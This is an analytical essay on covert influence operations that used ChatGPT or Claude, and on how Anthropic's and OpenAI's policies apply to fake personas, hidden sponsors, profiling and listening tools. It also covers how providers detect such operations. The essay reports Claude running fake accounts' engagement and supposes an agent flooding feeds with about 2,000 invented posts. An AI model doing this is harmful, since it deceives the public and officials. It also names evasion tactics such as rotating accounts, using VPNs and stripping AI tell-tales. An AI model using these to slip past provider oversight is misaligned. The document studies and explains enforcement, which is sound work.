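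The people who worked for a Russian front in Latin America probably believed in it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its operators hired local people to do the research, apparently without telling them about Russia. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators seem to have run the center through an invented woman called Mia Clark. OpenAI concluded that the employees had acted in good faith and that much of what the center published was their own work.

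A real employee who did honest research on Indian migration to Argentina still helped build a front. Under Anthropic's policy, an employee like this who used Claude to edit an article would not be intentionally concealing anything, but the person posing as Mia Clark would be. An AI provider that banned everyone connected with the center would punish people the operators had also deceived.

The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some were apparently meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw evidence linking the operation to Politology, a Russian organization that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. Anthropic connected its Central African radio case to the same organization, so the two companies may have been looking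 at different branches of one enterprise.

### Bylines and newsrooms

OpenAI reported an Iranian operation alongside the one in Latin America and named it "Bogus Bylines". Its operators offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to small and midsize publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) gives some of the names, such as "Ervin B. Hoskins" and "Sophia Gonzalez", and reports that most of the journalists were described in their biographies as living in the United States. The operators used ChatGPT to revise the articles and write the cover letters to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

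The journalists were fake personas, but real editors chose to print their articles. Readers could take this as a sign that someone independent had thought the work worth publishing. The operators could have gained the same credibility by secretly paying a real American freelancer to submit the articles. A rule against fake identities would not cover that arrangement, but Anthropic's sponsorship clause would.

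LKM Company, a French advertising agency, owned the 70 apparently local news sites in case GTG-54002, so it didn't need to persuade any editors. Anthropic found that LKM had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some written from scratch and others rewritten from real journalists' work. It would slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none.

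Anthropic concluded that LKM changed its politics according to who was paying. This is plausible for an agency, but Anthropic could not confirm any customer, and a network might also slant stories both ways to attract readers. The best evidence of a client is the network's coverage of the Democratic Republic of Congo. It published 318 articles on the country, most of them favorable to the government, and on September 11, 2025, several sites ran nearly identical articles on Congo's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Still, those 318 articles make up less than 4% of the total, so a Congolese client would not explain most of what the network published.

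The common-source clause fits this case better than the sponsorship clause because applying it doesn't require identifying the customer. All 70 sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, which was enough to show that one operator controlled them. LKM also had Claude write to a fixed format, with three or four internal links in every article, to improve the sites' search rankings. The source-seeding clause now covers this practice, but Anthropic introduced it more than a year after LKM registered the domains.

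### Testimony written for a government

Hidden sponsorship can do more harm when the audience is a small group of officials. In GTG-84002, Anthropic banned an account it linked with high confidence to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials. The user worked from a doctrine file that called for dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The user also tried to influence how the United Nations saw the war in Sudan, where UN human rights investigators had criticized the UAE's conduct.

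The user created a front organization by copying the identity of a real Swiss group, then published state-written human rights reports under its name. The user also borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organization and had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the UAE in either speech. Even if both speakers agreed with every word, the Council would have mistaken a government's case for the evidence of independent local witnesses.

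In its list of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session of the Council, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. It is safer to conclude only that the user prepared the speeches for delivery.

The UAE-linked user also funded and coordinated a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts. One of the operation's internal reports was unusually frank about the value of hiding the sponsor, calling the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

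### Known outlets and disguised sources

Staff at Russian state media can hide where a story came from, even though the outlets can't easily hide who owns them. GTG-24015 covers four people who used Claude to do editorial work for such outlets. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's international news service Sputnik. This person had Claude turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so each seemed to have several independent confirmations. Anthropic reports that the same person spread false and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

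The sponsorship clause applies only weakly to what Sputnik publishes under its own name. The common-source clause fits better, because the deception was to make one story look like several. The sponsorship clause applies more clearly to a contractor in the same case, who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and also supplied a Telegram channel that claimed to be independent. The channel reworked pro-Kremlin material to look like local Latin American commentary.

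In a case tied to Russian state media, Anthropic found that Claude had flagged some claims as unverified and the user had told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Removing such warnings deceives readers in much the same way as disguising a shared source, because readers come away thinking that somebody has checked the story.

### Articles signed by someone else

These operations all involved governments, state media or a covert network for hire. In much legal persuasion, too, someone other than the client delivers the message. Suppose a soft-drinks company wants to stop a sugar tax. Its agency has Claude draft an opinion article, then pays a cardiologist $2,000 to sign it and send it to a newspaper.

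The payment matters more than the ghost-writing. When a chief executive signs an article that staff wrote, readers know whose interests it serves. Readers of the cardiologist's article believe a doctor reached this view and have no reason to suspect that a drinks company chose the topic and the arguments, even if the cardiologist has opposed sugar taxes for twenty years.

American law generally lets the cardiologist keep quiet about the sponsor. Newspapers often ask contributors about conflicts of interest, but no general federal law requires someone who writes a policy article to name a domestic sponsor. The law is stricter if the article promotes a drink, because advertising rules then apply. If the client is a foreign government, the Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign clients to register and label what they distribute.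 Anthropic's clause goes further than the law by covering the domestic article against the tax. The agency could comply by adding a line about who paid. If an editor cut that line without asking, the agency would not have intentionally concealed anything.

### Influencers and employees

The thirty food bloggers are breaking American law as well as Anthropic's policy. The Federal Trade Commission treats an endorsement as deceptive if it hides a connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement. Payment and free products both count. The disclosure has to be clear and hard to miss, so thanking "my friends at the supermarket" at the end of a long post isn't enough. The same posts would comply with both the law and the policy if they had a plain "paid ad" label at the top.

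Political influencers face looser disclosure rules in the US. If a campaign paid the bloggers to praise a candidate, federal election rules generally wouldn't require them to say so in their posts. The campaign would have to report its spending, but the report might list only the agency that handled the payments. California has required a notice on such posts since 2024, and the EU's labeling rule for political ads also covers them. Anthropic's clause treats political and commercial promotion the same way, so it is stricter than the law for an American campaign outside states like California. OpenAI would not let the campaign use ChatGPT to write the posts at all.

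Employee advocacy schemes give staff ready-made posts to share from their own accounts. The supermarket might have Claude write ten posts about its new bakery and invite cashiers to pick one. A cashier who praises the bread must disclose that they work there. According to the FTC's guidance, listing the employer on a profile page is not enough, since most readers of a post never look there. Posting "I work here and I love the new sourdough" is enough if the cashier sincerely means it.

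The scheme becomes more troubling if the chain asks its cashiers to post against a bill that would raise the minimum wage. The FTC's rules on endorsements don't cover opinions about legislation, so they don't require the cashiers to disclose their employer. Readers would also learn less from "I work here" than they did in the posts about bread. They would probably assume that a low-paid worker who opposed a higher minimum wage had thought of the arguments without help, and might find the post persuasive for that reason. Anthropic's policy would bar the chain from hiding its role, but neither the policy nor a label would help a cashier who felt unable to say no to a manager.

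### Think tanks and their donors

Think tanks are a harder case because most sponsors don't dictate what a report says. Suppose a gas company gives a research institute $1 million a year for general expenses, and the institute publishes a report in favor of gas heating. Its researchers may have held that view before the company gave anything, but the company may have chosen the institute because they did.

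American law requires organizations to tell the public little about who funds them. Charities report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy of the form normally omits the names. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that had required charities to give the state's attorney general the same information, partly because the rule risked discouraging donors. However, witnesses who testify before House committees on behalf of an organization must disclose payments from foreign governments related to the subject of the hearing.

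Anthropic's clause refers to the sponsorship of "content or messaging", which suggests that it covers support for the report, not all support the institute has ever received. If the gas company commissioned the report, the institute would break the policy by using Claude to write it while hiding the commission. Calling the report "independently funded" would misrepresent its sponsorship even if the company had never seen a draft. A private general donation is harder to classify. The fairest reading lets an institute keep its ordinary donors private but requires it to name any donor who chose the topic, approved the text or paid specifically for the work. A company could still buy influence through general funding, since researchers may take that funding into account without being told to.

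An opaque think tank is still different from the Burke Institute. Scholars at an ordinary institute know that they work there, and critics can question them about their methods. Fukuyama's name appeared on the Burke Institute's website, but this did not give critics a scholar they could question.

### Letters in residents' names

Officials often treat letters from the public as a rough measure of what residents want. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, according to Canary Media. In June 2025, its board voted on rules that favored electric heaters over gas ones. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected the rules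 seven to five after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who paid for it. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. That connection doesn't prove that the gas company paid for the campaign.

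The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders and asked whether they had sent or authorized the messages. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three knew nothing about the messages. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the people who answer such an inquiry are probably not a random sample. The agency said it had too few replies for a definitive conclusion. California Environmental Voters, a group that supported the rules and has called for a criminal investigation, points to similar denials from residents in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

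CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. At one message per person, about 4% of those contacted would have had to respond, which is possible. The headline's claim that AI-generated comments "swayed" the board is also stronger than the evidence. People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But about 250 people took part in the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

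It isn't clear how the campaign used AI either. CiviClick's website offers help writing custom letters instead of the identical form letters such campaigns usually send. If a resident read and approved a custom letter, the opinion is real, but the wording may still mislead officials, who tend to give personal letters more weight than form letters because they take more effort to write. Software that produces 20,000 different letters makes each resident look more committed than someone who clicked a button. The letters would reflect the correct number of opponents but exaggerate how strongly they feel. Anthropic's rule against misleading people about "how widely a view is held" doesn't obviously cover that.

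Sending a letter in the name of someone who never agreed to it is much worse, and may be illegal as fraud or impersonation. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a federal agency received on internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Broadband firms had paid companies to collect supporters' names, and those companies invented many of the comments. Several of the companies paid penalties, but the attorney general did not find that the broadband firms had known about the fraud.

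American law has fewer rules about hidden payers. Federal lobbying law generally doesn't require organizations to report what they spend on getting the public to write to officials, though some states do. California's Bot Act requires disclosure when automated accounts are used to try to influence a sale or a vote, but it isn't clear that an email in a resident's name counts as an automated account, and a bot label wouldn't reveal who had paid.

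Anthropic's sponsorship clause explicitly covers messages meant to influence officials. A company running such a campaign on Claude would need the residents' agreement, and could avoid hiding the sponsor by stating in every letter who organized and paid for the campaign. This disclosure would go further than federal law requires, and would let residents decide whether to lend their names to that sponsor. OpenAI's policy is stricter still because it prohibits lobbying, as the maker of VoterVoice learned in 2023. A similar campaign on ChatGPT would probably break the rules even if every resident had approved the letter and knew who was paying.

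## When one system both listens and posts

Whoever paid for the letters to the Los Angeles air regulator knew what they wanted its board to hear before anyone contacted a resident. Some firms sell a system that starts before the client has chosen a message. It collects what the public is saying, helps the client choose a reply, and posts that reply from accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. Such a system includes a complete social listening service and begins with the same work as the supermarket that only counted complaints.

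### From a count to a campaign

The operator begins with ordinary sentiment analysis, labeling each post by topic and attitude, and then divides the audience into groups. The operator can group people by their complaints using only the posts, but grouping them by age, region or politics means guessing those traits. The model then recommends a counter-narrative for each group, a message designed to answer or displace the view that the analysis found. People who worry about winter bills might get a message about hardship payments, while people who think their electricity company is greedy might get one about the cost of new power lines.

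A competent press office does much the same. The work stops being press work when the operator has the model write messages in the voices of invented people and posts them from accounts the operator controls. The operator then measures the reaction and uses the results to plan the next batch. For example, an operator could try five themes, using ten invented people for each, and keep the theme that drew the most replies from real people. Advertisers test slogans in a similar way, except that people can see they are looking at an advertisement.

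The providers' rules apply at different points in this sequence. Labeling posts and recommending a message don't break either company's rules on their own. Grouping can break them if the operator assigns named people to groups, because OpenAI forbids classifying individuals by personal traits and Anthropic forbids tracking them through their online activities. Anthropic's clause on fake personas first applies when the model writes in an invented voice, and its clauses on hidden sponsors and hidden common sources first apply when the operator posts. OpenAI covers all three with its general ban on deceit.

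Anthropic's policy forbids users to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" systems designed for deceptive campaigns. A programmer who has Claude write the collection software for such a system therefore breaks the policy before the system collects any posts.

### An electricity company answers its critics

Suppose an electricity company raises its prices by 8% and has a model read 10,000 public posts about the increase. The model classifies 6,000 of them, or 60%, as negative. About 8,000 accounts wrote the posts, which drew 2 million views. Half of those views went to posts from 40 accounts, which averaged 25,000 views each, while the other accounts averaged about 126.

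The company uses the model to profile the owners of those 40 accounts. It then drafts a reply in its own name. Next, it writes 50 replies in the voices of satisfied customers and publishes them from 50 accounts. Finally, it checks how readers reacted.

| What the company does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the negative posts | Allows it; **doubtful** if the company already plans fake replies | Allows it |
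| Finds that 40 accounts drew half the views | Allows the figure; **doubtful** for a list of names | Allows the figure; **doubtful** for a list of names |
| Profiles the owners of the 40 accounts | Forbids it for private individuals; **doubtful** for politicians and reporters | Forbids classifying them or inferring sensitive traits; **doubtful** if the model only summarizes public posts |
| Replies in its own name | Allows it if the reply is truthful | Allows it if truthful; **doubtful** if officials or voters still have to decide on the price |
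| Drafts 50 replies in customers' voices | Forbids it if the aim is to mislead people | **Doubtful** until someone uses the drafts |
| Publishes them from 50 accounts | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Measures the reaction to the 50 replies | Forbids it as part of running the campaign | Probably forbids it; **doubtful** because no rule covers supporting work |

It is unclear whether the count is exempt because Anthropic's surveillance section exempts aggregated analysis unless it is done for "the purposes prohibited above". If "above" refers only to that section, a count made to prepare fake replies is still exempt. A broader reading would also include the section on deceptive campaigns, which comes earlier in the policy. The narrower reading is more natural because the sentence is about what one section prohibits. An analyst who knows that the count will be used in a fake campaign could still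 break the rule on contributing to such systems.

The concentration figure is useful to the company without any names. Half of what people read came from 0.5% of the accounts, so answering a few widely read posts may do more good than buying advertisements. Somebody will then ask which accounts they are. A list of the week's most-viewed posts with their authors' names resembles a file of press clippings, and it would be odd to call that surveillance. But ranking people by influence arguably classifies them by social behavior, which OpenAI forbids, and updating the list every week comes close to tracking them.

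The company breaks both providers' rules before it has deceived anyone, when it has the model read a year of each critic's posts and record where she lives, how she votes and whom she talks to. Read literally, Anthropic's tracking clause also protects any reporters among the 40 account holders, although any press office would want to know what a reporter had previously written about energy.

Replying in its own name is the easiest step for the company to defend, but the reply can still depend on the profiling. Suppose the company learned from a critic's old posts that she was behind on her bills, and then publicly offered her a hardship payment. The offer would be honest and signed, but it would tell her followers that she is short of money. Under OpenAI's rules, the company also has to consider who decides the price, because explaining an increase to a customer is customer service, while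 a campaign urging a regulator to approve one may count as lobbying.

Anthropic's clause covers creating fake personas "in order to mislead people" as well as operating them, so it can apply to the 50 drafts before any are posted. It wouldn't apply if the company had invented the 50 customers only to train call-center staff or to check whether its reply answers the likely objections, because nobody outside the company would be misled. But both uses need customers who object to the price rise, and these 50 are all pleased with it. OpenAI prohibits using its services to deceive people, and nobody has been deceived yet if the drafts haven't been posted. OpenAI's help page lists fake comments and testimonials among its banned uses, but only for political campaigning.

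If the company publishes the replies from 50 accounts, it breaks several of Anthropic's rules, because it invents the speakers, hides its own role and conceals that every reply has the same source. It also breaks OpenAI's bans on deceit and spam.

The earlier monitoring makes the fake replies much more effective. Fifty favorable posts scattered at random would lower the negative share only from 60% to 59.7%. But the company knows which threads people read. If the five busiest each have 20 replies, 15 of them hostile, adding ten fake replies to each cuts the hostile share there from 75% to 50%.

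A company could also hand the whole sequence to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Suppose it connects Claude to its monitoring feed and social media accounts and tells it to bring the negative share below 50%. The agent could do that by adding just over 2,000 favorable posts, without changing any customer's mind. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through connected systems, so the company would be responsible even if nobody had told the agent to invent customers.

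### Two firms that ran the whole sequence

The Philippine marketing firm Comm&Sense Inc followed almost the same sequence as the electricity company. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that people using accounts connected to the firm had given ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics, especially President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, asked it to suggest themes for replies, and then asked for large batches of comments on each theme. The comments were typically no more than ten words long, in English or Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most of them praised Marcos or criticized Vice President Sara Duterte.

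The Kenyan marketer who asked Claude for tweets fifty at a time already had the arguments, whereas Comm&Sense used ChatGPT both to find arguments and to write comments. Using ChatGPT only to choose a campaign's themes might comply with the rules on OpenAI's current help page, but having it write the comments would break them.

OpenAI named the operation "High Five", partly after five TikTok channels the firm had set up to promote the president's agenda. Dozens of accounts with hardly any followers posted the generated comments under the channels' videos. On Facebook, other accounts replied to news reports by mainstream outlets. According to its prompts, the firm wanted to flood these comment sections, but it chose threads that were too big. It generated several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN News, which received about 23,000 comments, so the firm supplied a few percent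 at most. None of the comments OpenAI found online drew more than nine likes, replies or shares, and most drew none.

The firm also had ChatGPT write statistical analyses and sales pitches about the campaign, probably for its client and for future ones. The channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and some of their videos had more than a million views, which would help a sales pitch. OpenAI warned that the figures were unreliable because so many of the comments were fake. The campaign may mislead a paying client more than anyone else if the client relies on the seller for evidence of its influence. Comm&Sense also used ChatGPT for ordinary marketing material, so it seems to have sold covert influence alongside normal agency work, as LKM Company did in France.

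Comm&Sense analyzed posts and wrote comments as separate tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-as-a-service operator that combined them. The operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political outlook. When a real person posted something, Claude decided whether a fake account should like, share, comment on or ignore it. Claude also wrote the comments in the right language and drafted prompts for image generators.

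The Hacker News (2025), drawing on Anthropic's full report, describes at least four campaigns with different politics. One promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation, while another supported development projects and politicians in Kenya. The operator kept a structured record of each persona's traits, themes and past conversations so that the persona stayed consistent across posts. The accounts had instructions to respond with humor or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots.

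This operation had no separate listening stage that Anthropic's exception for aggregated analysis could cover. Claude read each post to decide what an invented persona should do about it, so even the reading was part of running the persona. An AI provider can also see decisions to ignore a post, which leave no trace on the platform.

Anthropic reports that the operation's accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure shows how many people the operation approached, but it is weak evidence of how many it persuaded. None of the content went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred long relationships and moderate opinions to sudden attention. The politics resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that any government was a client.

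### Fake accounts inside monitoring products

The case Anthropic labels GTG-54009 consisted mostly of monitoring. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used by or for "S2T Unlocking Cyberspace", apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every answer. The platform produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government documents, that broke sentiment down by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

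S2T's platform aggregated sentiment by nationality, but it also classified individuals. It recorded the locations of diaspora users and sorted them into supporters and opponents of the government. Anthropic thinks the intended customers were probably in the Gulf region. A government there could have used the briefings to plan its messages and the underlying records to find its critics.

The user also created more than 255 synthetic accounts and had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. The purpose of the accounts is unclear. Anthropic suspects that the user was stockpiling them for later use, but it caught the project at the pilot stage and doesn't think anyone had used them yet. Anthropic also describes the accounts' names as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so the user may have invented some of these people to train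 or test the classifier.

Alternatively, S2T may have wanted the accounts for spying. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on an S2T brochure from leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that would infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect their membership lists. A believable history of posts would help such an account get in. In that case the personas would have been talking to gather information, like the Overwatch personas sold to American police. Anthropic cited its rules on both surveillance and coordinated inauthentic behavior when it banned the account, though the profiling alone would have justified the ban.

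BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, was much further along. It was behind GTG-84005, the network of about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. The company presented its platform as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but in its own documentation it called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

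The cover story was plausible because the two kinds of work overlap. An analyst who fights fake accounts has to collect posts, map which accounts act together and follow a story as it spreads. An operator who runs fake accounts wants the same information about their own network. The simplest way to tell the products apart is to check which accounts the software controls, because an analyst has to read other people's accounts but has little reason to post from a thousand fake ones.

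BBS's platform combined census results, electoral data and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. It also used AI to rewrite articles for a fake news outlet called Malaysia Pulse. Some of the articles came from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media, and the platform removed the attribution so that they looked like independent Malaysian reporting. The operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil society organizations.

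Users could set the number of artificial views for each target, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the Malaysian prime minister's account. BBS's dashboards then showed users the view and like counts. For one senior official's account, the figures were in the millions, but Anthropic couldn't verify them. A client who read those numbers as public reaction would have been at least partly measuring the platform's own output. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, a natural customer for a counter-disinformation tool, but Anthropic found no sign that it got one.

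### ChatGPT's half-answer about a monitoring system

An office can monitor and post without combining the two in one product. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that generated short comments and cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters who flood a platform. Users in the cluster also asked ChatGPT to assess the risks to public opinion from protests, school bullying and traffic enforcement, which suggested to OpenAI that the users had links to China's public security system.

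They also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system to monitor online opinion. The system would automatically collect "harmful" information from the accounts of "key persons", store it, download videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT gave a general answer of about 500 words, with advice on storing and managing data but none on collecting it for surveillance.

That half-answer is open to criticism because the user had said the system was for watching particular people, and such a system needs to store records as much as it needs to collect them. Under Anthropic's rule against building or improving surveillance tools, the storage advice would be hard to justify. In ChatGPT's defense, general advice about storing data is easy to find, and ChatGPT withheld the part most specific to surveillance, so the answer probably did little harm. But a user who asked for one harmless-looking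 component at a time could get much further than one who described the whole system.

OpenAI doesn't report that the proposed system was meant to choose topics for the comments, so the case isn't evidence of a working loop between monitoring and posting. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and it rated the campaign Category One, the lowest category on the Breakout Scale.

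### GoLaxy and the public sentiment industry

The Beijing company GoLaxy sold opinion monitoring long before it could have used a language model to write posts. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, found that by 2009 it was marketing a monitoring system to government and corporate clients. Its promotional material gave the previous year's Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis a client would want to manage. In 2016 a central government directive made official bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy monitoring services, and steady demand from thousands of official bodies supports a large, competitive industry.

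An office that has to respond to criticism needs more than a chart, so many vendors also sell software for managing online commenters. An administrator can use it to assign tasks, hand out talking points and check who has posted. Most of these systems still depend on people. Within China, officials can also have posts removed, but they generally can't do that on foreign platforms, so they rely more on posting replies there.

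The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (August 2025) reported on leaked GoLaxy documents obtained by Vanderbilt University. The company publicly advertised itself as a firm that gathers data and analyzes public sentiment, but in the documents it claimed that it could reshape opinion for the Chinese government with a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes how Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analyzed the 399 pages. GoPro was supposed to follow political events and sentiment, identify targets, generate content and distribute it through hundreds of fake accounts.

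GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders, around the time Beijing imposed its national security law there in 2020. The electricity company did much the same when it looked for its 40 accounts. The people GoLaxy listed had far more to fear, because its clients included Chinese security agencies.

The clearest link between listening and speaking concerns Taiwan. One leaked document is a weekly report on Taiwanese public opinion for November 25 to December 1, 2023, shortly before the presidential election. It covered 634,448 items, compared the parties' messages and tracked how much attention the candidates got. A newspaper or a Taiwanese party might have paid for the same report. That December, GoLaxy recommended specific messages that it or others could push to exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion,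 according to The New York Times. The documents don't show whether GoPro then generated and distributed any propaganda automatically.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was real. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt, who released the files as *The GoLaxy Documents*, consider the system already operational. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson says he was most struck by "the adaptability of the personas". But Ohlberg notes that the fake accounts researchers found in the files were at an early stage, and that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to the company. In one campaign described in the documents, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy, apparently to little effect.

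GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong. After The New York Times contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Its claims about monitoring are easier to believe than its claims about persuasion, because it had sold monitoring for well over a decade, while much of the GoPro material is plans and pitches. The company says it uses DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, so a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't stop it.

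### What a listening vendor owes

GoLaxy produced both the weekly report and the recommended messages, so it could hardly claim not to know what the report was for. A vendor that sells only reports could make that claim more plausibly. App Developer Magazine's *When Social Listening Becomes Social Surveillance* points out that marketers' everyday dashboards use the same technology as government monitoring, and asks whether their vendors are responsible for who else they sell to.

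The vendor's best defense is that a count of complaints has many honest uses. The electricity company could have responded to its 60% figure by lowering the price, improving its help line or doing nothing. If the company invents 50 customers instead, that is its own decision, and it could have made the same decision after reading the newspaper. Holding vendors responsible for everything a client does later would also encourage them to spy on their clients.

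That defense gets weaker as the product does more. A vendor that supplies the names and profiles of the 40 critics has done the tracking itself, whatever the client does next. A vendor whose software offers to write "replies in customers' voices" and post them from a set of accounts has built a product with few honest uses. The client matters too, because a vendor that sells a monthly count of protest posts to a security service should expect someone to ask for the names of the people who wrote them.

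Anthropic's policy covers developers who build products on Claude as well as the people who use those products. Its rule on tools applies to those "designed to facilitate or enable" deceptive campaigns, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose dashboard, even if one client abuses it. The clause on profiles for sale doesn't specify whether the seller has to know that the buyer intends a prohibited use. OpenAI requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use the models to power their features. A listening vendor would normally be exempt, so OpenAI wouldn't review its client list in advance.

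Companies that supply data to listening vendors have sometimes held the vendors responsible for the uses they advertise to customers. In 2016 Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia, which sold location-based monitoring of social media, after the American Civil Liberties Union obtained records showing that it had marketed the service to police for watching protesters.

A fair standard would hold a vendor responsible for what it designs and advertises, and for what it keeps supplying once it has good reason to suspect abuse. The vendor could meet much of that standard by leaving names out of its reports unless a client gives a good reason for wanting them. Contract terms that ban covert campaigns are worth having, but they achieve little unless someone checks that clients follow them.

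Listening vendors are unusually well placed to check for a client's fake posts, because those posts end up in the data they collect. If 50 similar replies praising the electricity company appear in its busiest threads within a week, a competent analyst should notice them, since they distort the count that the company is paying for. The analyst can't be sure who wrote them and should ask. If the company admits it was behind the replies and asks which worked best, a vendor that answers is helping to run the campaign.

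## What the enforcement record shows

A social listening vendor can notice a client's fake replies because it reads the threads they appear in. Anthropic and OpenAI often have to recognize the same client earlier, from what it types into Claude or ChatGPT before it publishes anything. A single request is rarely enough to identify an influence operation, because agencies with honest clients make many of the same requests.

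### How investigators find an operation

Anthropic first checks users' conversations automatically with classifiers, programs that look for signs of a violation. It also has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. One likely sign is a request for many short comments that sound as if ordinary people wrote them. According to OpenAI, the users behind "Tech and Tariffs" often specified the number of comments they wanted, a short character limit and a colloquial tone.

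Operators who automate their requests make them in an even more regular pattern. The man in Bangladesh who invented news stories used a program called "fake_news_3.py", which asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts in every batch. He rotated through 29 accounts, partly to avoid detection, but such an unusual combination of requests can link the accounts to one another.

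Clustering means grouping accounts that seem to have the same operator, for example because they connect through the same server, pay with the same card or paste in the same instructions. Anthropic found that two of its three Chinese "stability maintenance" cases shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location by routing traffic through another computer. The user it linked to the United Arab Emirates loaded the same doctrine file into hundreds of sessions. This saved the user from explaining the mission each time, but it also put the same identifying text in every session.

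Operators also reveal a lot in what they write to chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Iranian users hid their country from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were.

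Investigators next match drafts with published posts by searching online for unusual sentences that the model wrote. In the Rudnev campaign, OpenAI found a published article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that somebody had removed the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In another operation, which placed articles on African news sites, somebody removed the dashes so clumsily that the text no longer made sense.

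A match can also lead investigators to material that the provider's own model had no part in creating. According to OpenAI, the Burke Institute case began with an investigation into AI-generated social media posts that promoted the institute's website. On that website, investigators found the copied scholarship and the sovereignty index, neither of which ChatGPT had produced.

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and credits the other two to outside tips. One tip came from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, and the other, about the Kenyan marketer, came from OpenAI.

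Meta supplied the lead for "No Bell", OpenAI's name for the operation on African news sites. Facebook's records showed that people in Russia and Ukraine ran some of the pages posing as African news outlets. OpenAI could see the drafts, along with feedback in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini model, so Google may have had more evidence.

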